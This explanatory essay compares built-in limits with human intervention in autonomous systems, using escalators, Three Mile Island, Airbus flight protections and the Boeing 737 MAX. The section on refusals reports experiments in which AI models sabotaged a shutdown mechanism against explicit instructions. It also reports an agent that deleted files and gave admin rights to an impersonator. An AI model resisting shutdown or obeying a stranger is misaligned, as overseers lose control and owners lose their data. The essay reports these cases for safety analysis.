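# Built-in limits or human intervention: how autonomous systems are kept safe and who is responsible

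## Two ways of making an autonomous system safe

An autonomous system is a machine or program that keeps acting without a person directing each step. Designers and operators can keep such a system from doing harm in two broad ways. They can build in limits that block certain actions or automatically stop the system when something goes wrong, or they can rely on people to watch it and step in. Aircraft, driverless cars, trading systems, AI programs that run tasks on a computer, and weapons all use some mixture of the two. The mixture also affects who gets the blame when a system fails.

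An ordinary escalator has both kinds of protection. Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department describes eight safety improvements in its *Guidelines for Modernising Existing Escalators*, written for escalator owners. Two are fixed guards, such as brush bristles that keep shoes and loose clothing out of the gap beside the steps. Five detect a fault and respond automatically. For example, one stops the steps when something gets wedged against the side panel, and another, an auxiliary brake, comes on before the speed passes 1.4 times its rated value. The eighth is the emergency stop switch, which a person has to press.

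Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, just outside Boston. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat, and the escalator kept running. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and nobody pressed the marked stop button. Two people pulled at him briefly and moved on. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later. According to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*, about a dozen people walked by before one of them called 911.

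The same escalator caught a second rider that July. This time the person just ahead hit the button, and the rider suffered only a hand injury (WHDH, *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station*, 2026). Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. Between the two incidents, the transit authority had run a campaign reminding riders that they could use the button. The campaign may have helped, or it may just have been luck that someone was standing a step away, and two incidents are too few to know which.

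### Limits that come before the action

A *preventive constraint* is a limit, built in or set before operation, that stops the system from taking a given action. Some are much harder to get around than others.

The strongest built-in limit is removing a capability, so that the system has no means of taking a particular action. An AI agent (a program in which an AI model plans and carries out tasks) cannot erase a customer database if it lacks the password, however badly it misreads its instructions. Perez explains that this works even on a model that nobody can fully predict, because the model only produces output, such as a request to send an email. Ordinary software around the model has to carry out the request, which it cannot do without the credentials.

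A *hard limit* blocks some uses of a capability without removing it, and the system's operator cannot override the block in normal use. A governor that caps a truck's speed is one example. Someone with deeper access can still change the limit. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, built to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to safety. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

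A *refusal* is a system's decision not to carry out an instruction. It is weaker than a block from outside because it depends on the same component whose judgment is in doubt. Perez collects experiments in which that judgment failed in opposite directions. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen AI models and found that some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. Most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which contains standing orders that outrank anything a user types. In a separate case, an agent was far too obedient, deleting its files and handing over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The shutdown trials were contrived and provide little evidence of how often such failures happen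 in ordinary use, but they are still a good reason not to rely on an instruction to a model as if it were an outside block.

A *soft limit* is a warning or resistance that the operator can override, like an "Are you sure?" box or a pedal that pushes back. It comes last because it only works if the operator heeds it. The ranking of the last two is rough, though, because a warning that a careful operator reads may well stop more bad actions than a refusal that anyone can talk the system out of.

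### People who step in

Human intervention is easiest to sort by when it happens. A person can approve an action before it runs, take over while it is running, or repair the damage afterwards. Pressing an escalator's stop button is a takeover, while restoring deleted files from a backup or unwinding a mistaken trade is a repair.

Takeover and repair are both forms of *compensatory intervention*, which is human action that corrects, stops or repairs what the system has already begun or done. "Compensatory" here means making up for a failure, as a driver does by steering slightly left when a car pulls to the right. It does not refer to paying damages.

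Writers on safety disagree about whether an *approval prompt*, which asks a person to allow or deny one action before it runs, counts as prevention or intervention. Perez counts human approval as preventive, together with narrow permissions, because neither halts a system that is already running. *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), a University of York essay by the safety engineer John McDermid, instead defines control before operation as deciding whether to deploy the system at all. A person who accepts or overrides the system's individual recommendations is then exercising control during operation.

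Both classifications are partly right. An approval prompt is preventive in its timing, because it appears before anything has gone wrong. But it only prevents anything if a person reads the request, understands it and is willing to say no. This dependence on a person matters more for working out how the safeguard will fail, because approval prompts fail through human error. McDermid gives the example of a reviewer who knows only what the system provides about the case and ends up "simply clicking 'OK'".

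### Why engineers prefer to design the danger out

Safety engineering has a standard order of preference among safeguards. The older edition of the US military's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882C*, lists four steps: design for minimum risk, incorporate safety devices, provide warning devices, and develop procedures and training. The later edition keeps the principle. According to AcqNotes' *System Safety*, the goal is always to eliminate the hazard if possible, and otherwise to work down a list of measures from most to least effective, within the constraints of cost, schedule and performance.

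The list is in this order because each measure further down adds something that has to go right at the moment of danger. If there is no gap beside the steps, a shoe can't get caught in it. If there is a gap with a sensor behind it, the sensor has to work. A warning has to work, and someone has to heed it. Training only helps if people received it, perhaps years earlier, and remember it in time. At Davis station, the only protection left was at the bottom of the list, and it depended on people who had probably never been trained to use it.

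*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) explains system safety through the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field. Leveson defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to an accident if it coincides with worst-case conditions in the environment. Designers can often keep the system out of that state, even though they can't control conditions such as the weather or other drivers. Leveson also treats operator error as a product of the operator's working environment, which implies that telling operators to be more careful is a poor substitute for changing their controls.

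Researchers who study systems of many software agents make a related distinction between *regimentation*, which makes a violation impossible by design, and *enforcement*, which detects a violation and responds with a sanction. Ghoroghi (2026) applies this distinction to buildings in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, but notes that a designer who can make a command impossible to execute often can't rule out a bad physical state.

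Suppose a rule requires a bedroom to stay above 18°C. A checking program can block any command to switch the heating off, but the temperature could still fall below the limit on a cold night or if the boiler fails. Ghoroghi therefore requires two further safeguards. A certified backup controller must be ready to take over whenever the checker blocks a command, because the building may otherwise have no workable control. A person or system must also keep monitoring after a command goes through, in case the prediction behind the approval was wrong. A series of permitted commands can also create a problem, because each may use some of the building's stored heat or spare electrical capacity until there is no margin left for a reasonable request.

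Stopping is not always safe. A *safe state* is a condition that a system can enter when it cannot continue safely. An escalator can simply stand still. But as Perez explains, halting a chemical plant abruptly can set off the runaway reaction or toxic release that the operators wanted to avoid, so they have to shut it down in a fixed order. The time needed to reach a safe state also varies widely. According to the University of York essay, a driverless car may need a few tens of seconds to slow down and pull over, while a ship may have to keep operating for several days to reach port.

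### The time a person has

Human intervention only prevents a harm if it is quick enough. Noticing the problem, deciding what to do and acting on the decision must together take less time than the harm takes to become irreversible:

*t*(notice) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *T*

*T* is the time from the first detectable sign of trouble to the point where the harm can no longer be undone. The time for acting includes the machine's response, such as the time a train takes to stop after the driver applies the brakes.

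Having enough time to intervene does not ensure that people will. At Davis station, seeing the man took no time and pressing the button would have taken a second, so almost all of the twenty minutes passed in deciding whether to press it. Trained pilots also often fail to intervene. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation project which found that pilots break off only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to do so.

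In the University of York essay, McDermid adds knowledge and skill to time as conditions for effective control. Both affect the inequality, because a person who doesn't understand the system's limits takes longer to notice that it has crossed one, and a person who hasn't practised the takeover recently will be slower and clumsier at it. Automation makes the second problem worse, since people gradually lose skills that the machine normally exercises for them.

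Sometimes no person could intervene in time. In one scenario in Perez, an agent sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. One solution is an automatic off switch, such as the mechanism that suspends trading in a share when its price leaves a set range. The same inequality applies, but a machine does the noticing, deciding and acting. The other solution is to make *T* longer. For example, a speed limit or a minimum distance between trains can ensure that a train is able to stop in time with the brakes it has. The driver is still needed, and the preventive constraint gives them enough time to intervene.

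Early warning also helps, though how much depends on the speed of the system. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor caught about 95% of rule violations by AI agents, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. If each step takes five seconds, that average is less than twenty seconds of notice, which is plenty for an automatic block but practically useless to a supervisor who is away or overseeing ten other agents.

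### What each safeguard is worth

A simple model shows how the two approaches combine. The expected loss per action is

*p*(1 − *c*)(1 − *h*)(1 − *r*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fB*

where

- *p* is the share of the system's actions that are dangerous;
- *c* is the share of those that the constraint stops;
- *h* is the share of the remaining dangerous actions that a person stops;
- *r* is the share of the resulting harm that someone manages to repair;
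- *L* is the loss from one dangerous action if nothing stops or repairs it;
- *f* is the rate at which the constraint wrongly blocks good actions;
- *B* is the cost of one such wrong block.

In an invented example, one action in a thousand is dangerous (*p* = 0.001), and each would cause $100,000 of harm. The constraint stops 90% of dangerous actions, a person stops half of the rest, and repair recovers a fifth of the harm. The constraint also blocks 1% of good actions, which costs $20 each time.

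| Safeguards in place | Harm per action | Wrong blocks per action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Repair only | $80 | $0 | $80 |
| Person and repair | $40 | $0 | $40 |
| Constraint and repair | $8 | $0.20 | $8.20 |
| Constraint, person and repair | $4 | $0.20 | $4.20 |

With these numbers, removing the constraint raises the harm from $4 to $40, while removing the person raises it only to $8. This follows from choosing 90% for the constraint and 50% for the person, and a system with a weak constraint and an excellent operator would show the reverse. In general, though, each layer makes the others worth less. The person saves $40 per action when there is no constraint and only $4 when there is one. A company that has just installed a good automatic block will therefore see a weaker financial case for paying attentive supervisors, even though the supervisors are as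 good as before.

The cost of wrong blocks, the second half of the formula, can exceed the benefit of the constraint. It is only $0.20 per action when each wrong block costs $20, but if each cost $5,000, it would be about $50 per action, more than the $36 of harm that the constraint prevents. A wrong block could plausibly cost that much wherever stopping is itself dangerous.

Even escalators have this problem, because a sudden stop can throw riders off their feet. According to Perez, Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising its stop buttons for fear that pranksters would press them and injure people. It put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. In terms of the model, not publicising the buttons kept false stops rare but also made it less likely that anyone would stop the escalator in a real emergency. London's railway byelaws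 instead impose fines for using an emergency device without reasonable cause, which discourages pranks while leaving the button easy to find.

The formula leaves out the supervisor's wages and the good actions that the supervisor wrongly stops. It also uses one average loss for every dangerous action, which poorly describes a system that usually causes small losses and very occasionally a catastrophe.

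### When the layers fail together

The multiplication in the formula is valid only because *h* is defined as the share of dangerous actions a person stops *among those that have already got past the constraint*. People who use this kind of reasoning often measure how many dangerous actions a reviewer catches in general, and then multiply as if the two layers were independent.

They rarely are, because the constraint and the reviewer both tend to catch obviously dangerous actions and miss subtle ones. Suppose the reviewer catches half of all dangerous actions in a test but only a tenth of those that the constraint misses. With the other numbers unchanged, adding the reviewer then reduces the harm per action from $8 to $7.20, rather than to the $4 that the test result would suggest.

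A good constraint can also make its human backup worse, so raising *c* can lower *h*. In the example above, a dangerous action reaches the reviewer once in 10,000 actions. Perez points to research showing that people become less vigilant when they monitor a process that rarely needs them, and that they tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong.

The University of York essay also requires that a supervisor's knowledge come from somewhere other than the system being supervised, because otherwise the control may be illusory. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979, shows what can happen when it doesn't. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts how two maintenance workers trying to fix a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the plant's feedwater. The reactor shut itself down, as designed, and the backup cooling started within seconds.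 But a pressure relief valve had opened and jammed, and cooling water was draining through it. Water from the backup supply couldn't get through because someone had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed their position.

The operators were the last layer of protection, but they could not directly see the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank. The automatic system received that reading, but the control room did not display it, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They wrongly concluded that there was too much water, overrode the automatic system and shut off the remaining auxiliary pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of the core melted.

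A hard limit that kept the operators away from the pumps might have saved the plant, but its designers would have had to be confident that no accident would ever need the operators. A journalist whom Elish quotes thought that the plant "would have saved itself" if the operators had left it alone. The journalist may be right, although two of the automatic protections had already failed by the time they intervened.

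### Duty, blame, answerability and liability

"Who was responsible?" can mean at least four different things, and an accident may have a different answer for each.

*Prospective responsibility* is a duty to prevent harm, which a person holds whether or not any harm ever occurs. Hong Kong's law on escalators assigns this duty explicitly. According to EMSD, the owner and anyone who manages or controls an escalator must keep it in safe working order, have a registered contractor maintain it at least monthly, and have a registered engineer examine it at least every six months.

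*Blame* is a judgment that someone acted badly. It usually requires that the person knew or should have known what was happening and could have done something about it. *Answerability* is the duty to explain what happened, whether or not one was at fault. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm or bear a penalty, and in some areas of law a company can be liable without having done anything blameworthy.

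In the case of the death at Davis station, many people would blame the riders who walked past, who could see the man and could have reached the button. But the transit authority, not the riders, was responsible for maintaining the escalator and responding to emergencies. The authority also had to answer the family's question, reported by Elevator World, of why its staff took more than 22 minutes to reach him. Legal liability depends on further questions, including what the authority should have done differently.

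Perez notes that if everyone has the power to stop a machine, it may be impossible to trace responsibility to any one person afterwards. In *Holzhauer v. Saks & Co.* (1997), a Maryland case about an escalator, the court declined to infer from the accident alone that the operator had been negligent. Some writers fear that systems with greater autonomy could create a *responsibility gap*, in which harm occurs but no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame.

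### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish, who studied the history of accidents in automated systems, worried about nearly the opposite outcome, in which the wrong person is blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a situation in which a human operator who had little control over an automated system takes the moral and legal blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

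Three Mile Island is one of Elish's main cases. Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The presidential commission that investigated found systemic problems at the plant, but it wrote near the start of its report that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor, "except for human failures". The operators had no control over much of what went wrong. Managers had known for weeks that the clogged pipe was causing problems and chose not to shut the reactor down. They had also told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves, to save time and money. Engineers had designed a control room that left out information the operators needed.

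Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that people judged them as though they had as much control as their job title suggested, and largely overlooked others who had at least as much influence over the outcome. The idea of a moral crumple zone therefore doesn't cover every operator who gets the blame. It doesn't apply to an operator who ignores an alarm despite having good information, enough time and a working override. The riders at Davis station had complete control over the one thing that mattered, so it doesn't apply to them either.

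This gives companies a questionable reason to put a person in charge of a machine. Perez cites the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who warn that designers may want a human in the loop to absorb liability, even when that person has no effective way to prevent harm. Ben Green studied 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they lend legitimacy to the algorithms by relying on a check that people cannot perform. Such a supervisor adds almost nothing to *h*, but the company may still find one worth paying for because of the liability they absorb.

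## Aircraft: limits on the pilot and the Boeing 737 MAX

Airline pilots have years of training, a full set of controls and a colleague in the next seat, unlike the token supervisors whom a company might hire to absorb liability. Even so, aircraft makers have disagreed for decades about how far to trust pilots. Computers on Airbus airliners block certain manoeuvres outright, while Boeing has generally let the pilot overrule the computer. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, exposed a further problem. Boeing had let software push the aircraft's nose down, and relied on pilots to correct the software within seconds if it went wrong.

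### How Airbus limits the pilot

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends a signal to a computer, which moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The computer can therefore cap what the pilot asks for. Since the A320 of 1988, Airbus has used this to keep its airliners inside their *flight envelope*, the range of speeds, angles and forces within which an aircraft stays controllable and undamaged. Airbus lists these main limits, which apply in the computers' ordinary mode, called normal law:

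| Limit on | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) | A stall, in which the wing loses lift |
| Speed | Control difficulties and structural damage from flying too fast |
| Pitch (how far the nose points up or down) | Climbs and descents that are too steep |
| Bank | Turns that are too steep, or rolling upside down |
| Load factor | Forces that could damage the structure |

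Load factor is how heavy everything on board feels compared with level flight, where it is 1 g. Aviation Today puts the Airbus limit at 2.5 g. The structure has a 50% margin beyond that, so it should survive about 3.8 g, but the pilot cannot exceed 2.5 g however hard they pull.

*Fly-by-Wire Augmented Manual Control*, by Niedermeier and Lambregts, engineers at Germany's aerospace research centre and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes limits that work in different ways. Normally, the pilot uses the stick to set how sharply the aircraft manoeuvres. Close to a stall, the stick sets the angle of attack instead. If the pilot lets go, the aircraft settles at the angle where the protection began. If the pilot pulls all the way back, it goes to the largest angle the software allows, which is generally below the angle that gives the most lift. When the aircraft flies too fast,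 the computer raises the nose and the pilot can no longer push it down.

These limits partly replace a natural safeguard that Airbus's control software takes away. A conventional aircraft tends to return to the speed for which the pilot has trimmed (balanced) it, and US rules require that flying slower than that take a steady pull. An Airbus instead tends to hold its flight path when the pilot lets go, even if its speed changes. Its software works from a quantity known as C*:

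*C\** = Δ*n* + (*V*c / *g*)*q*

Here Δ*n* is the change in load factor at the pilot's seat, *q* is the rate at which the nose is rising, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and *V*c is a fixed speed of about 240 knots that sets the relative weight of the two terms. (Airbus's own version varies the weight with airspeed.) The stick sets a target for *C\**, and the computer moves the tail surfaces to reach it. The formula does not return the aircraft to a chosen speed, so the aircraft could slow towards a stall if neither the pilot nor the automatic throttle corrected the speed. Airbus needed the protections at the edges of the flight envelope to show regulators that the aircraft was as safe as a conventional one.

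### Boeing's softer limits

Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, uses a formula with one more term:

*C\*U* = *C\** − *K*(*V* − *V*ref)

*V* is the current airspeed, *V*ref is the speed the pilot has selected, and *K* is a constant. If the aircraft slows below the selected speed, the extra term makes the computer lower the nose until the aircraft regains that speed. Because this preserves the conventional behaviour, Boeing could certify the aircraft under the existing rules and had less need for hard limits.

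The 777's limits are therefore soft. As the pilot approaches one, warnings sound and the controls become heavier. Below a minimum speed, the pilot can no longer trim away the force and has to keep pulling. A pilot who keeps pulling can still stall the aircraft or exceed 2.5 g. The 777 also has a guarded switch that gives the pilot direct control. An Airbus has a comparable mode, called direct law, but Flight Deck Friend's *Airbus vs Boeing Differences in Design Philosophy* notes that the crew can't select it manually.

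Flight Deck Friend quotes Boeing's stated philosophy that the pilot is "the final authority for the operation of the aeroplane". *Final authority* is the power to decide when the person's commands conflict with the machine's. Airbus also holds pilots responsible for the safety of the flight, but doesn't give them that power at the limits of the flight envelope.

### The argument over the override

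Aviation Today reports an exchange between Ron Rogers, an A320 captain who directed aircraft evaluation for the Air Line Pilots Association, and John Lauber, the head of Airbus's safety office in Washington. Rogers wanted pilots to be able to override the limits, because a pull of more than 3.8 g might damage the aircraft, but less than hitting a mountain would. He also thought that pilots might need to exceed the limits after an upset that the designers hadn't foreseen, such as one caused by another aircraft's severe wake turbulence.

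Supporters of an override cite a China Airlines Boeing 747SP that was crossing the Pacific in 1985 when the crew shut down one of its four engines. The autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust until it reached the limit of its authority and disconnected. The aircraft then rolled over and dived from 40,000 feet to 9,000 feet in about two minutes. As the crew pulled out of the dive, the load exceeded 5 g and tore off large parts of the tail, but they landed in San Francisco.

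Lauber replied that an Airbus would never have got into the dive. When its speed fell too low, the computer would have stopped holding altitude and let the aircraft descend to regain speed. That is plausible, provided the protections were still working at the time. The case also supports Rogers less than it first seems. The crew recovered with 9,000 feet to spare, so they may not have needed 5 g, and Rogers's own proposal, a button on the stick that would add half a g with each of two presses, would have allowed a maximum of only 3.5 g.

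Lauber's best argument concerns the more common emergency, in which a pilot suddenly sees the ground ahead. An Airbus pilot can pull the stick fully back without worrying about a stall. The computer finds the best angle of attack, retracts the speed brakes and applies take-off thrust. Lauber said that pilots who do this lose less height than pilots who fly manually, and that in most such accidents 100 feet is the difference between survival and death. With an override button, the extra half g could turn an approaching stall into a real one. Airbus would also have to train pilots to use the button, with no data to base the training on.

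Lauber conceded that the designers have probably not foreseen every circumstance. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether more flights would end badly because a pilot could not use the aircraft's full performance or because a frightened pilot misused it. Neither side had a count of such cases. Few pilots experience close to 2.5 g, even in training, so it is hard to believe that many would handle 3.5 g well on their first attempt.

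### When the protections drop out

Airbus says that the normal-law protections survive any single failure, but that some or all can disappear after multiple failures. The computers then fall back to alternate law, which has fewer protections, or to direct law, which links the stick directly to the control surfaces. Pilots therefore have to remember limits that the computers usually enforce when something else has already gone wrong.

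In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to alternate law without angle-of-attack protection. Niedermeier and Lambregts write that the number of warnings confused the crew. The copilot held the nose up for long periods. Despite an audible stall warning, the aircraft stalled and fell into the sea.

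An A320 crashed near Perpignan, France, in 2008 while its crew were testing the stall protection. Ice had frozen two of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack sensors in place. Because those two agreed, the computer rejected the third, which was correct. The crew deliberately slowed down and waited for the protection to activate, but it never did. By the time the aircraft stalled, the automatic trim had moved the tail to its full nose-up position. The trim then switched off, and the pilots never trimmed by hand, although the display showed a message to do so. The nose rose from 8 degrees to 58 degrees while the pilot pushed the stick fully forward.

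The French investigators thought the crew had found it difficult to go back to trimming by hand because they were used to automatic trim. If so, the automation had weakened the crew's ability to take over from it. To reduce the number of sudden handovers, Airbus has been upgrading its older fly-by-wire aircraft since 2020 so that the autopilot can stay engaged through more sensor failures and more protections remain available in alternate law.

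### When the protection causes the danger

A hard limit can also act when it shouldn't. On October 7, 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet near Learmonth, Australia, when false spikes appeared in its angle-of-attack data. The software that screens out bad data missed them. The stall protection used them, and the flight control system twice pitched the aircraft sharply down, although it was in no danger of stalling. The load factor reached −0.8 g, enough to throw anyone without a seat belt against the ceiling, and more than 100 people were injured.

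The crew regained control and landed, so human correction saved this flight. But Airbus provides no single switch that removes the computer from control, and Niedermeier and Lambregts point out that pilots find it very difficult to trace odd behaviour in such a complex system to one faulty sensor. Bad data is also a risk with Boeing's approach. In 2005 a 777 climbing out of Perth pitched up to nearly 20 degrees because a design error in its software had brought a failed accelerometer back into use.

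Bad data inside the computer can do the same. On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from its pilots. On November 28, Airbus warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and regulators ordered airlines to fix the affected computers before further passenger flights. The recall covered about 6,000 A320-family aircraft, most of which only needed an earlier version of the software. These computers carry out the pilot's ordinary commands as well as enforcing limits, so the incident is evidence about fly-by-wire in general more than about hard limits.

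### What the accident record shows

Niedermeier and Lambregts cite a count of 27 stall accidents in transport operations between 1993 and 2008, which killed 848 people. None involved a fly-by-wire aircraft, but the count leaves out the Perpignan and Air France crashes. Sensor faults had disabled the protection in both.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain why none of the 27 accidents involved fly-by-wire aircraft. If these aircraft made a tenth of all flights in those years and were no safer than the others, the probability of no such accidents among the 27 would be 0.9²⁷, or about 6%. If they made a fifth of all flights, it would be about 0.2%.

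It is much harder to say how much the limits contributed. Fly-by-wire aircraft are newer, so they also tend to have better displays and warning systems, and the airlines that can afford them may spend more on training and maintenance. Airbus says loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89% for the latest generation of aircraft with envelope protection, but a comparison between generations also reflects everything else that improved.

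Neither figure can settle the argument between Rogers and Lauber, because both figures group aircraft with hard limits together with aircraft with soft limits. Airbus names the Boeing 777 and 787 as examples of aircraft with envelope protection. A useful test would compare the two designs on similar routes, with similar crews and over similar periods. Fatal accidents are so rare in both that even this comparison might take decades to show a difference.

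### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX is an updated version of a much older aircraft with mostly mechanical controls. Its engines are larger than its predecessor's, and Boeing had to mount them higher and farther forward. This made the control column feel too light in some unusual conditions, such as close to a stall, according to the FAA's review of the aircraft (2020). The FAA's rules require controls that make the pilot pull harder in those conditions.

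Part of Boeing's solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. Like a soft limit on the 777, it was meant to make the pilot pull harder near the edge of the envelope. But it did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that sets the aircraft's overall balance. The pilot's column moves only the elevator, a hinged surface at the back of the stabiliser. If the stabiliser moves far enough, the elevator cannot counteract it.

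As Boeing first delivered it, MCAS worked like this:

1. It was active only when the pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps fully retracted.
2. If the reading from an angle-of-attack sensor passed a threshold, it moved the stabiliser nose-down, for about ten seconds in the accidents.
3. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel.
4. If the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

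The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could activate it. Each activation moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position, so repeated activations could move it further than the elevator could counter.

On paper, the pilots still had final authority. They could disconnect the electric trim motor with two cutout switches between the seats, then move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand. But they first had to recognise that they needed the switches, and Boeing's pilot manuals did not describe MCAS before the first crash.

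### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing did consider the possibility that MCAS might activate by mistake. It rated the hazard as "major", a category well short of "catastrophic", because it expected pilots to deal with it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this reasoning after the crashes. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, Boeing relied on four assumptions, which were consistent with FAA rules and guidance:

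- pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it by using the controls in the normal way;
- this would take no exceptional skill or strength;
- they would act immediately to relieve the force on the column by trimming or changing the flight conditions;
- they would follow the emergency steps they had memorised.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating the sensor failure that might cause the movement. The pilots felt a heavier column and saw the trim wheel turn, but the test left out nearly everything that made the problem confusing. In the real aircraft, the bad sensor reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and produced alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

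CBS News reports that Boeing assumed pilots would respond to an unwanted activation in about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to one, and found the condition "catastrophic". Boeing recorded the result in six internal documents over several years but never told the FAA or the airlines.

The difference between four and ten seconds did not by itself decide whether an aircraft crashed. Pilots could gain time by trimming the nose back up after each activation, and both accident crews flew for minutes. But whenever they trimmed back less than MCAS had just moved the stabiliser, they had less time left. Meanwhile, they had to work out what was wrong while the stick shaker was going and their instruments contradicted each other.

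### The crew who coped

On October 28, 2018, a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. An earlier repair had miscalibrated the sensor, so it read about 20 degrees too high. The aircraft took off for Jakarta with passengers that evening.

The stick shaker started as the nose lifted and continued for the entire flight. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain eventually turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches, then turned it back on. The problem returned almost at once, so the captain turned the trim off again and left it off. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

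According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic staff, a pilot travelling in the cockpit's spare seat had recognised what was happening and told the other two what to do. Airliners do not normally carry a third pilot, and this one could watch and think while the other two kept the aircraft in the air. The flight therefore does not prove that any competent crew could have managed.

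After landing, the captain reported the instrument warnings but not the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches. The people who took over the aircraft the next morning therefore didn't know about the one action that had worked.

### The two crashes

Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta on October 29 with the same faulty sensor. The crew countered the first two activations. They then extended the flaps, which disabled MCAS for almost two minutes, although nothing suggests that they knew why the problem had stopped. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS started again and pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The crew trimmed it back up each time, but not far enough on the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

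Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to recognise the failure and to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The immediate remedy was therefore to inform pilots better. Boeing and the FAA had decided that the software needed changing, but they did not think the risk justified further immediate action. An FAA office began reviewing MCAS in January 2019. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* describes the office's draft report, which found that Boeing had met every certification requirement but implied that the assumptions about pilots' reaction times were faulty. FAA managers were still reviewing the draft when the second aircraft crashed.

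Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 left Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. Shortly after take-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees higher than the right. MCAS activated, and the captain only partly reversed its effect. After a second activation, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, as the directive had instructed.

But the stabiliser was still too far nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder recorded two brief electric trim inputs, which were possible only if the switches were back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

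The crew's first correction was too small, and they departed from the directive if they turned the trim back on. But they had identified the problem and used the prescribed remedy within a few minutes of take-off, on an aircraft with no known fault. The safeguard failed even though the crew got most of the response right, so it left very little room for ordinary human error.

### Redesigning the software

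The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, and cleared it to fly again in November 2020. The main changes took work away from the pilot:

| | At the time of the crashes | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | MCAS used one | The computer compares both, and MCAS cannot act on readings that differ by more than 5.5° |
| Activations | Could repeat five seconds after each correction by the pilot | One for each time the angle of attack rises too high |
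| Authority | A fixed movement each time, regardless of the stabiliser's position | Movement stops while the elevator can still control the nose |
| Faulty commands from a flight computer | Pilots had to respond in time to one very rare type of failure | The computers check each other and shut down faulty trim commands |
| Alert that the two sensors disagree | Worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display | Standard on every aircraft |

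The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system no longer depend on how promptly the crew carry out an emergency procedure. Boeing had counted on people correcting nearly all failures (*h* close to 1 in the earlier formula). The redesign instead prevents most of the dangerous commands.

The new limits restrict the software, whereas those on an Airbus restrict the pilot. MCAS's authority is capped so that a pilot can still overcome it by pulling on the column alone. Boeing kept its commitment to the pilot's final authority, but had to put hard limits on the automation for pilots to have that authority in practice.

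Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong but not which one, so the only cautious response is to disregard both. Disregarding both works for MCAS because the aircraft rarely flies in the conditions that call for it. The comparison would not catch two sensors that failed in the same way, as two did at Perpignan. Pilots also still have a role. Boeing revised or added eight emergency procedures, and every US airline pilot had to complete special training before flying the MAX again.

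### Who took the blame and who paid

*Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) summarises the Indonesian investigators' final report, which lists nine contributing factors and treats Boeing as the catalyst for a disaster that also required the other factors. One of the nine was poor pilot training, according to DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019). The House committee's staff put most of the blame on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA.

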